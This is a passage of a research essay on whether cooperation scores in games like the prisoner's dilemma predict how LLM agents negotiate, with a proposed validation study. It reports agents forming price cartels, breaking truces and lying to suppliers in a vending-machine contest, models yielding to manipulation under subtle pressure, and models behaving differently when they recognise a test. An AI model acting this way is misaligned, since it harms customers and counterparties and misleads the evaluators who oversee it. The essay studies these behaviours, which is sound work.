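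But niceness and warmth are different qualities. Axelrod called a strategy nice if it was never the first to defect, a rule about moves that a program can follow without saying anything friendly. Warmth in the MIT competition refers to how an agent speaks and listens. Therapist 2.0 was about as warm as an agent could be, yet it tried to take nearly everything.

Niceness in Axelrod's tournaments and warmth in the MIT negotiations also succeed for different reasons. Nice strategies did well for Axelrod because the same players met again and could return each other's cooperation. The MIT agents never repeated a negotiation with the same partner and kept no memory of earlier ones. Warmth helped them because partners were less likely to walk away from a friendly agent. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, the partner can neither leave nor respond, so cooperating only lowers the player's score.

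Therapist 2.0 combined warmth with firmness, so a better parallel is tit for tat, the program that won Axelrod's tournaments. Tit for tat was nice because it cooperated first, and firm because it then copied its opponent's last move, including any defection. Dual concern theory recommends something similar for people. A one-shot cooperation score can't detect this combination, because it only records whether an agent gives something up, and the game has no later round in which the agent could stand its ground.

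The competition could still provide a direct test of the predictive claim. Vaccaro and colleagues have promised to release all the prompts, so someone could have the 197 finalists play a prisoner's dilemma and correlate their choices with their competition results. With that many agents, a correlation as small as about 0.14 would be statistically significant, although all the agents would be versions of one old model.

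### Agreeable agents and what they give away

Other researchers have given agents personalities from a standard list, which avoids differences in how well people write prompts. An early example, *LLMs with Personalities in Multi-issue Negotiation Games* (Noh and Chang, 2024), used ten personalities for GPT-4 Turbo, each high or low on one of the "Big Five" traits that psychologists use to describe people. One of these traits is agreeableness, the tendency to be kind and accommodating. The agents played 1,000 games in which they divided $100, and 500 in which they divided ten apples, ten bananas and ten crepes.

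The first player valued an apple at $1, a banana at $2 and a crepe at $3, while the second valued them at $3, $2 and $1. If they split everything equally, each got $30. Each got $40 if the first player took all the crepes, the second took all the apples, and they split the bananas equally. They had six rounds to agree, and both got nothing if they failed.

Agreeable agents reached more deals in both games, but disagreeable agents exploited them when there was only money to divide. In completed deals between the two types, the disagreeable agent took $67 of the $100 on average when it made the first offer and $59 when it went second. In the fruit-and-crepe game, their results were much closer. The agreeable agent's best deals came near the Pareto frontier, so it could give its partner a lot and still do well itself.

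This is evidence that trades across issues can protect an agreeable agent from exploitation. But the comparison between agreeable and disagreeable agents rests on only about ten games, because Noh and Chang ran each pairing in the multi-issue game five times with each player going first. The players' priorities were also exact opposites, which makes good trades unusually easy to find.

Even GPT-4 Turbo didn't behave like a purely selfish negotiator. Of the 130 multi-issue games that reached the last round, only 66 ended in a deal, although the player who refused the final offer got nothing. An aggressive partner therefore risked losing the deal by making its final offer too late or too low.

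Keluskar and colleagues gave the same personality to both sides of a price negotiation and ran 100 negotiations for each combination of model and personality. The table shows the percentage that ended in agreement. The blunt prompt is the milder instruction described earlier, and the hostile prompt is the harsher one.

| | Ordinary | Agreeable | Blunt | Hostile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37 | 71 | 16 | 1 |
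| DeepSeek V3.1 | 18 | 26 | 7 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 31 | 60 | 10 | 0 |

Making the agents agreeable nearly doubled how often GPT-4o and Claude reached a deal, while the rise for DeepSeek could be chance. Elsewhere the paper gives Claude's ordinary rate as 40 per cent, which would make its gain smaller. The hostile agents still bargained, and hostility seems to have mostly affected whether GPT-4o accepted offers. It moved from its opening offer in 90 per cent of hostile negotiations, close to its usual 95 per cent, but hardly ever accepted an offer.

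Keluskar and colleagues report how often the agents agreed, but not how they split the money. Both sides also had the same personality, so the experiment can't show what happens when an agreeable agent faces a hostile one. Noh and Chang's results suggest that the agreeable agent would be more likely to reach a deal than a hostile agent in its place, but on worse terms.

In the teamwork tasks, by contrast, agreeable prompts made no significant difference. The damage a single hostile agent did depended on its place in the team's order. GPT-4o's research teams usually completed 10.5 milestones, but they completed 9.7 when the hostile agent was first and 4.2 when it was second. Keluskar and colleagues treat this as a pilot, but it shows that an agent's disposition can have different effects even on the same task.

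Telling agents to cooperate may matter more than giving them any personality. Jiang and Akçakır (2025), in *Explicit Cooperation Shapes Human-Like Multi-Agent LLM Negotiation*, ran role-plays in which each agent had an alternative to a deal. Success rates were 50 to 80 per cent lower without an explicit instruction to cooperate. For example, if agents succeeded 80 times in 100 with the instruction, they would succeed only 16 to 40 times without it. Making the agents agreeable had only a marginal effect.

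That seems to conflict with the large effect of agreeableness on GPT-4o and Claude. But the experiments used different tasks, and an adjective such as "kind" leaves more to a model's interpretation than an order to cooperate does. In the prisoner's dilemma, one sentence about the goal also made several models switch from cooperating to defecting. If models respond this strongly to stated goals in both settings, a game score may predict how a model negotiates only when the two prompts set similar goals.

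### When warmth is worth its cost

An agent's average surplus, counting failed negotiations as zero, is its agreement rate multiplied by its average surplus per deal. Warmth tends to raise the agreement rate but lower the surplus per deal, so the value of warmth depends on how often the agent would otherwise fail to agree.

In the MIT rental negotiation, agents reached a deal 63 per cent of the time, and each deal earned them about 2,220 points more than the 500 they would have got without one. A 50-point increase in warmth raised the agreement rate by about a fifth, to 75 per cent, but cut the gain per deal by about 4 per cent. The average gain per negotiation, including those that ended without a deal, therefore rose by roughly 14 per cent (1.19 × 0.96 ≈ 1.14).

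If an agent already agreed 97 per cent of the time, the same loss per deal would lower its average surplus by about 1 per cent even if it never failed again, because its agreement rate would rise by only 3 per cent (1.03 × 0.96 ≈ 0.99). Many newer models agree nearly that often, including all those that haggled with honest suppliers in *E-Commerce Bench*. The 2025 finding that warmth raises average surplus may therefore not hold for them, at least in negotiations with patient partners.

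In the MIT data, the partner's warmth matters more than the agent's own. An agent gained 228 rental points from being 50 points warmer and 325 from having a partner that was 50 points warmer. Someone choosing an agent controls only that agent's warmth, so they would see the 228-point gain. A self-play test would show a gain of about 553 points, because both sides become warmer together.

Warmth in these negotiations also differs from cooperation in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, because a designer who cared only about points would have chosen a fairly warm agent but would never have chosen to cooperate. Yet the people who entered both rounds made their agents less warm and more dominant, on average, after seeing how the agents had performed in the preliminary round. They may have noticed what their agents gave away in deals more readily than the deals their agents failed to reach.

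### Bargaining style and model strength in Project Deal

The MIT competition varied only the prompts, while Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), the office market described earlier, varied both the prompts and the model. Claude first interviewed each of the 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell and how they wanted their agent to bargain. Some asked for a friendly agent, while others told theirs to negotiate hard and start with very low offers.

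Anthropic ran the market four times, producing 782 deals in total. The run that counted produced 186 of them, worth just over $4,000. Two runs used only Claude Opus 4.5. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting the smaller Haiku 4.5 instead.

The stronger model, Opus, got better prices, by about $2.50 an item on average whether it was buying or selling. Among the 44 items that both models sold in the mixed runs, the gap was $3.64. Opus sold a broken bicycle for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38. People with Opus also completed about two more deals each.

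Aggressive instructions made no statistically significant difference. Items from aggressive sellers sold for about $6 more, but nearly all of that gap arose because these sellers had set asking prices about $26 higher. Aggressive buyers paid $0.56 more than others, a difference well within the range of chance.

Anthropic concludes that model quality mattered much more than style. The evidence that model quality mattered is stronger than the evidence that style mattered little. Anthropic assigned the models at random, but people chose their own instructions, and those who asked for aggression may have differed in other ways. The estimate for aggressive buyers is also imprecise, since its significance level implies a 95 per cent interval from a saving of about $3.30 to an extra cost of about $4.50. Hard bargaining could have saved buyers as much as having Opus did, and the experiment might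 well have missed the effect.

Style may also have mattered less in the market because, with more than 500 items on offer, an agent that drove away one buyer could look for another, whereas an MIT agent had no second chance to make a deal over the same chair. The market agents mostly haggled over prices, so we can't tell from the results whether a friendly agent would learn more about its partner's priorities in a negotiation over several terms.

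Project Deal offers little support for cooperation scores as a predictor of bargaining, because it compared only two models and can't show which difference between them produced the better prices. The model that bargained better did come from the more cooperative line. In Affonso's games, Opus 4.6, the successor to the Opus model in Project Deal, cooperated much more often than Haiku 4.5. But mathematics scores would probably have predicted the same winner.

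## How to build a test that could predict negotiation performance

To settle the question, a study would have to measure disposition, capability and negotiation results in the same agents. Its designers would first have to decide whether to include social dilemma games, and some researchers think they shouldn't.

### Testing properties instead of whole dilemmas

A post on the forum LessWrong, *why another round of prisoner's dilemma is unlikely to be helpful*, expands on the Cooperative AI Foundation's doubts about toy experiments and raises four objections to judging agents by how they play these games.

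- The games are too simple for their results to carry over to richer settings. Adding detail makes it hard to tell cooperativeness from general reasoning ability.
- Models respond to wording that has nothing to do with a game's structure, and they have probably met the famous games in training.
- Models may not pursue goals well enough for their choices to mean much. An agent that cooperates only because it is a poor strategist could give false reassurance.
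- Models may recognise an artificial game as a test and behave differently because of it.

Lorè and Heydari's results support the objection about wording. The objection about weak strategy fits GPT-4o, which sometimes worked out the better move and then chose at random. It fits newer models less well, because the recent models in *CoopEval* defected when defecting had the higher payoff and cooperated once a contract gave cooperating the higher payoff.

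The post proposes breaking cooperative behaviour into separate properties of agents. Some experiments would show how a property affects outcomes, and others would measure how much of it a given agent has. For example, earlier research found that agents manage a shared resource more sustainably when they consider what would happen if everybody acted as they do. A 2025 workshop produced the initial list of 27 properties, grouped into five clusters. The post doesn't apply them to negotiation, but the connections in the right-hand column are easy to draw.

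| Cluster | Examples | Possible role in a negotiation |
|---|---|---|
| Basic motives | Altruism, spite, patience | How much of the surplus the agent tries to keep |
| Modelling itself and others | Predicting responses, judging whom to trust | Working out the other side's priorities |
| Communication and commitments | Credibility, deception, keeping promises | Sharing information without losing by it |
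| Norms | Following norms, concern for reputation | Judging which offers the other side will see as fair |
| Strategy | Looking for Pareto improvements, resisting exploitation | Finding trades and refusing poor deals |

This kind of profile could explain a bad result as well as predict it. In Cosentino and colleagues' car negotiations, the models were good at identifying the other side's priorities but bad at getting something in return for a concession, a difference that a single cooperation score would not show.

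The post acknowledges that its list of properties may be wrong. If the list omits or misdefines an important property, later researchers may have to discard work that relied on it. The post therefore still includes simulated dilemmas to check whether agents with certain properties behave as predicted.

An analysis with 27 properties and 25 models would have more predictors than cases, so it could fit any set of results perfectly, including random ones. Researchers would have to choose three or four properties in advance, and they could use theories of negotiation to guide that choice.

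Simple games are still worth keeping as one measure among several, because they are cheap to run and an experimenter can change one rule while keeping everything else the same. When the average payoff rose from 7 to 80, Tewolde and colleagues could attribute the rise to contracts because the models and games were otherwise the same. In a long negotiation, a new rule changes what the parties say, which changes their offers, so the cause of a different result is harder to isolate. Property tests also need their own tasks, and a small game is an obvious way to measure altruism.

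### Measuring ability and tendency separately

Several of the 27 properties mix capability with disposition. For example, an agent may be able to deceive but rarely do so, or it may try to deceive and fail. Two studies from 2026 show how to separate capability from disposition.

*Capability Is Not Propensity* (Shah, Kartik and Karkar, 2026) asked seven models to help one side in ten invented local disputes, such as where to put a shelter. In one condition, the models wrote honest advocacy that acknowledged another group's strongest concern. In another, the user applied subtle pressure by asking for the sharpest framing, brief caveats and less room for opponents. In a third, the user openly asked the models to make it sound as if reasonable people already agreed. Another model rated how much each answer helped to manipulate people, from 1 (not at all) to 5. The table gives the average ratings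 for four models.

| | Honest advocacy | Subtle pressure | Open request | Refused or redirected the open request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku | 1.0 | 2.6 | 1.0 | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.0 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet | 1.0 | 2.5 | 3.4 | 20% |
| Gemma 4B | 1.0 | 2.2 | 4.0 | 0% |

Haiku always refused or redirected the open request, so it looks perfectly safe on that test, but it had the highest manipulation rating of the seven models under subtle pressure. The Claude models scored close to the maximum when the prompt directly asked for a fair compromise, so lack of ability doesn't explain this. Across all seven, subtle pressure raised the manipulation rating by 1.17 points and lowered the rating for representing opponents' concerns by 1.67.

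An agent negotiating for a client is under subtle pressure. Nobody tells it to cheat, but it has to decide what to leave out. A prisoner's dilemma is more like the open request, because a model can easily see which answer looks cooperative. But the study is a small pilot, and no opponent replied to what the models wrote. The main judge was also a Claude model, although a second judge mostly agreed with it.

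A short prompt about treating other groups fairly lowered GPT-5.4's rating under subtle pressure from 2.1 to 1.3. As in the games, the measured disposition depended on both the model and its instructions, so researchers should test the agent with the instructions it will have when deployed.

*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats too much cooperation as a failure. It defines scales for 28 dispositions, each running from −3 to +3. On the cooperativeness scale, an agent at 0 cooperates only when that serves its assigned goal. An agent at −3 refuses joint work even when its survival depends on it, and an agent at +3 helps a partner almost regardless of the consequences for itself.

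Each question has a range of cooperation levels at which an agent should answer correctly. In one example, a sales agent needs one more sale to earn a bonus, and a colleague asks to share a promising customer. If they share, both narrowly miss their targets. The right answer is to refuse, and an agent at level +1 or above is expected to get it wrong. Agents that cooperate too little are expected to get other questions wrong. Researchers estimate an agent's level from which questions it answers correctly.

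On this scale, an agent that represents one side in a negotiation should cooperate on matters of process, such as sharing necessary documents. If it gives up substantive terms to keep the partnership going, it is over-cooperating. The Giver in the earlier example, which always settled for a surplus of 2, would probably score badly, although it would get a perfect cooperation score in many games. The battery measures competitiveness separately, so an agent can score high on both cooperation and competitiveness, which is consistent with dual concern theory.

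Concessions can be useful, because every trade across issues involves them, so a good negotiation question would have to specify what the agent gets in return. Every question also includes a goal, so the answers may partly reflect how well a model follows instructions, as they do when a game prompt includes an instruction to maximise points.

Romero and colleagues have not yet used the battery to place any model on the scales. One language model wrote the questions and another judged the range of levels for each. For cooperativeness, the two agreed exactly on 62 per cent of the 420 questions and came within one level on 97 per cent. This agreement is evidence that the questions are consistent, but whether they predict behaviour remains to be tested.

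### Matching the test to the behaviour

Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* that a measure needs to be specific to the behaviour it is meant to predict. They gave 11 models four behavioural tasks, along with questionnaires about broad personality traits and about what the model intended to do in the particular task. In three of the tasks (risk-taking, honesty about confidence and yielding to a majority), the task-specific questionnaires correlated with behaviour at 0.40 on average. The best correlations for the personality traits were about 0.06 or 0.07.

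In those comparisons, the model could still see its questionnaire answers when it did the task. When the questionnaire and task took place in separate conversations, the link between answers and behavior largely disappeared for yielding to a majority, but more of it remained for honesty. Models' tendency to yield was not consistent from one conversation to the next, so no earlier measure could have predicted it.

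A study of negotiation should run the games and negotiations in separate sessions, because a model that can see its earlier choices may simply act consistently with them. It should also check that each agent's negotiation results are repeatable before trying to predict them.

A miniature negotiation would be a useful addition to the games. For example, an agent could be given two issues to negotiate, receive one message about its partner's priorities and make one offer. This would take little more effort to run than a prisoner's dilemma and would test whether the agent can use information about its partner to propose a trade. If the miniature predicts performance in full negotiations and the prisoner's dilemma doesn't, evaluators should use the miniature.

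### A validation study

The games need to produce scores that differ between models, and recent models rarely score differently in a one-shot game with a selfish goal. Experimenters could raise the reward for defecting in steps and record the level at which each model stops cooperating.

Suppose the model knows that its partner has already cooperated. If the model cooperates too, each gets 3 points. If it defects, it gets T points and the partner gets nothing. A model that values its partner's points at w times its own will cooperate when

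3 + 3w ≥ T, or w ≥ (T − 3) ÷ 3

A model that stops cooperating when T passes 5 has a w of about 0.67, and one that stops when T passes 6 has a w of 1. When T is above 6, defecting produces a larger joint total than cooperating. A model that still cooperates when T is 9 therefore reduces both the joint total and its own payoff, but doing so would raise its score on an ordinary cooperation measure.

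The game and negotiation prompts should state the goal in the same words, because changing the goal can reverse a model's choices. If every model defects when told to represent a client, the game scores can't help anyone choose between agents given that instruction.

The rest of the study could look like this:

- Games. Each model plays a prisoner's dilemma, a public goods game and a trust game, each in five wordings that change the story and the labels. Agreement between wordings shows how reliable the scores are.
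- Negotiations. Each model takes part in three multi-issue negotiations with fresh random point tables, so that it can't guess the other side's priorities from the names of the issues. Some tables should allow no acceptable deal, to catch models that agree to anything.
- Partners. Every model meets the same eight partners, a mixture of language models and simple programs. The researchers keep a second group of partners back to see whether the results hold with strangers.
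- Capability. Besides general benchmarks, each model gets both sides' point tables and has to find the deal with the highest joint surplus. It also reads a transcript and ranks the other side's priorities.
- Records. The researchers compare every recorded move with the model's raw answer, since parser errors can create false results.

If each model plays both roles in all three negotiations five times with each of eight partners, it takes part in 240 negotiations. Testing 85 models would take 20,400 negotiations, about a ninth as many as in the MIT competition.

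The researchers should choose the main outcome before they see any results. Three games and six measures of negotiation give 18 possible correlations. If the true correlations were all zero and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5 per cent level would be 60 per cent (1 − 0.95¹⁸). Joint surplus, with failed negotiations counted as zero, would be a sensible main outcome for anyone who cares about both sides. A company choosing an agent to represent it would care more about its own surplus, which could correlate negatively with cooperativeness.

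### Predicting results for a new developer

Cooperation scores can correlate strongly with negotiation performance because of differences between developers, even if cooperativeness has no connection with negotiation. Suppose developer A's three models cooperate 60, 65 and 70 per cent of the time and gain average surpluses of 30, 28 and 29 points. Developer B's three models cooperate 20, 25 and 30 per cent of the time and gain 18, 20 and 19 points. The correlation within each developer's models averages to zero across the two developers, yet the correlation across all six models is 0.97.

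A straight line fitted only to A's models predicts an average surplus of 33 for B's models, but the true average is 19. If researchers leave out only B's middle model and fit the line to the other five, it predicts a surplus of 18.8 for that model, close to the true 20, but this line was also fitted to B's other models.

The researchers should therefore leave out all of one developer's models at a time, predict their results from everyone else's, and repeat this for each developer. They should make the predictions first from capability alone and then from capability and cooperation together. The improvement is

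1 − (squared error with the cooperation score ÷ squared error without it)

If adding the cooperation score cuts the forecast's squared error from 100 to 91, the forecast has improved by 9 per cent. If the error stays the same or rises, the score doesn't help predict how well a new developer's models negotiate.

The full set of correlations would help explain the result. The table uses invented numbers to show the correlations to expect under three explanations.

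| Correlation between | Cooperativeness carries over | Games share only a format | Capability drives both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two different games | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Games and capability | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.60 |
| Negotiation and capability | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Games and negotiation | 0.35 | 0.00 | 0.42 |
| Games and negotiation, at equal capability | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Scores from the different games agree equally well in all three columns, so their agreement can't show whether they predict negotiation performance. The raw correlation between game scores and negotiation performance is highest when capability drives both, so only the bottom row can support the claim that cooperativeness itself helps agents negotiate.

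### How many models the study needs

The number of independent models needed to detect a correlation r is about

n = ((1.96 + 0.84) ÷ z)² + 3

where z is the Fisher transformation of r described earlier. The 1.96 sets the usual 5 per cent significance level, and the 0.84 gives the study an 80 per cent chance of detecting the correlation if it exists. A correlation of 0.3 has a z of 0.31 and needs about 85 models. A correlation of 0.5 has a z of 0.55 and needs about 29. Unreliable scores or a narrow range of models would weaken the observed correlation and raise both numbers.

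Models from the same developer also provide less evidence than independent ones. If models within a developer's family correlate at 0.5 on each measure, and families are as large as in Affonso's survey, a test would need about 185 models to provide as much evidence as 85 independent ones.

Testing more versions from the same companies soon stops helping. Under the same assumption, each developer contributes at most the equivalent of four independent models, however many versions it releases. The seven developers in Affonso's study could supply at most 28, and a study would need at least 22 developers to reach 85. A small model from a new developer may therefore be more useful than another version of Claude or GPT.

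Few research groups could test models from that many developers today, but they could publish a fixed set of games, negotiations and partners so that other groups can add new models without repeating the whole study. The partners would have to be open models or programs, because companies withdraw old models. Until enough results accumulate, researchers should report the estimate with its margin of error. With 25 independent models, the true correlation would have to be about 0.53 or more to have at least an 80 per cent chance of reaching significance, so a moderate relationship would still be quite possible after a null result.

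Another option is to create many agents from each model by changing the instructions, as in the MIT competition. Kocielnik and colleagues tested each model under about 54 combinations of settings and then pooled the correlations across models. This gives far more data and holds the underlying model constant, but cooperativeness might predict negotiation well among differently instructed copies of GPT-6 and still fail to predict whether GPT-6 or Claude negotiates better. The instructions could also produce the correlation directly, if a model told to be generous is generous in both tasks. The results would be most useful to a company that has already chosen a model and is deciding how to instruct it.

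### Broken agreements and harm to outsiders

Even a successful validation study would not show whether agents keep their agreements or how their deals affect other people, both of which matter in business. A one-shot game has no agreement to keep, and a negotiation test usually ends when the parties agree. Neither measures the effects on people outside the deal.

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in simulated and real businesses, runs a contest in which models operate competing vending machines for a simulated year. Its *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its games against GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. Inc. Russia reports that GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded the others not to sell drinks, which cost $1.50 wholesale, below $2.15 a bottle. It then immediately cut its own price to $2.14, and Opus's water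 sales fell to zero overnight.

Opus broke 11 truces across the games, compared with two for Sol and one for Kimi, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026). A negotiation test that stopped when the models agreed would have counted those truces as successes.

The cartel is a social dilemma. Suppose customers buy 90 bottles a day whatever the price. If all three sellers charge $2.15, each sells 30 bottles and makes a profit of $19.50. A seller that cuts its price to $2.14 and wins every customer makes $57.60. Keeping to the agreed price is cooperation, so it would raise a seller's cooperation score.

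If competition had brought the price down to $1.60, the sellers would have made $9 a day between them. As a cartel they make $58.50, and the extra $49.50 comes entirely from customers. Joint surplus includes the sellers' gain but not the customers' loss.

The contest's own score has a similar gap. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, the solo version, ranks models by how much money they have at the end of the year. A refund lowers that balance even when a customer is owed it. In the contest, Opus 5 paid $8.54 in refunds over six games, while Sol paid $655 and still won. (Some news reports gave $11,182 as Opus's result in the contest, but that was its average when it ran a machine alone.)

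The newer Claude Opus 5.5 considered colluding about thirty times and always decided against it, but it still lied to suppliers. In one run of the solo version, it lowered the prices it had paid its last distributor by about 21% and told a new supplier that the distributor had charged those amounts. A test should therefore measure willingness to fix prices with rivals separately from honesty with suppliers.

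The contest is better evidence that these problems occur than of how often each model causes them. It involved few games, and the models had instructions to make more money than their rivals. According to Inc. Russia, the researchers see it more as a set of observations than as a firm basis for comparing how trustworthy models are.

A negotiation test could measure promise-keeping by adding a stage after the deal, in which each party chooses whether to deliver what it promised and could gain by not delivering. The researchers would record how often each party kept its promises. They would also need a rule for distinguishing lies from mistakes. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning shows that it invented the number.

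The experimenters could include outsiders by adding a point table for someone who has no part in the talks. In the workshop example, the trade across issues gives the two firms a joint surplus of 60, compared with 20 for the even split. Suppose the trade also means running the machines at night, so a neighbour loses 50 points. The total for all three is then 10 with the trade and still 20 with the even split. An agent that cares only about the two firms would choose the trade, no matter how cooperative the agent is towards its partner.

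### Agents that recognise a test

The models in the vending-machine contest knew they were in a simulation. *why another round of prisoner's dilemma is unlikely to be helpful* cites several studies in which models changed their behaviour when they recognised an evaluation. This is likely to happen more in a textbook game, because it looks nothing like the work agents normally do.

The main danger for prediction is that some models change their behavior more than others when they recognize a test. A model that behaves well whenever it recognizes a test would score well in both the game and the test negotiation. If this effect accounted for half of the variation in each score, the two scores would correlate at 0.5 even if nothing else connected them, but game scores would not predict negotiation performance in real use. Leaving out one developer's models at a time might not reveal this, because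 every developer's models could behave this way.

Researchers can check whether recognizing a test changes how models behave by running the same negotiation in two versions. One would have obvious signs of a test, such as point tables and parties called Agent A and Agent B. The other would use realistic emails, invoices and company names, but each outcome would be worth the same to each party as in the first. If the cooperation score predicts results only in the obvious version, it is probably measuring how models behave when tested. Asking a model whether it suspected a test may also help, although a denial would not prove much. Researchers would have to ask after the negotiation, because the question itself could raise the suspicion.

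According to the post, tests of single properties can sometimes be easier to disguise than whole dilemmas. For example, researchers could give an agent ordinary work that includes an email in which a supplier accidentally reveals its lowest acceptable price, then see how the agent uses that information. But a disguise that works on one model may not work on its successor, so researchers would have to repeat the comparison for each new version.

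Real transactions would be the most convincing check. Anthropic's office market used real goods and money, and the organisers of a similar market could have the same agents play a set of games in a separate session beforehand. Real people have no point tables, so the organisers would have to ask them before the bargaining began what each term was worth to them.
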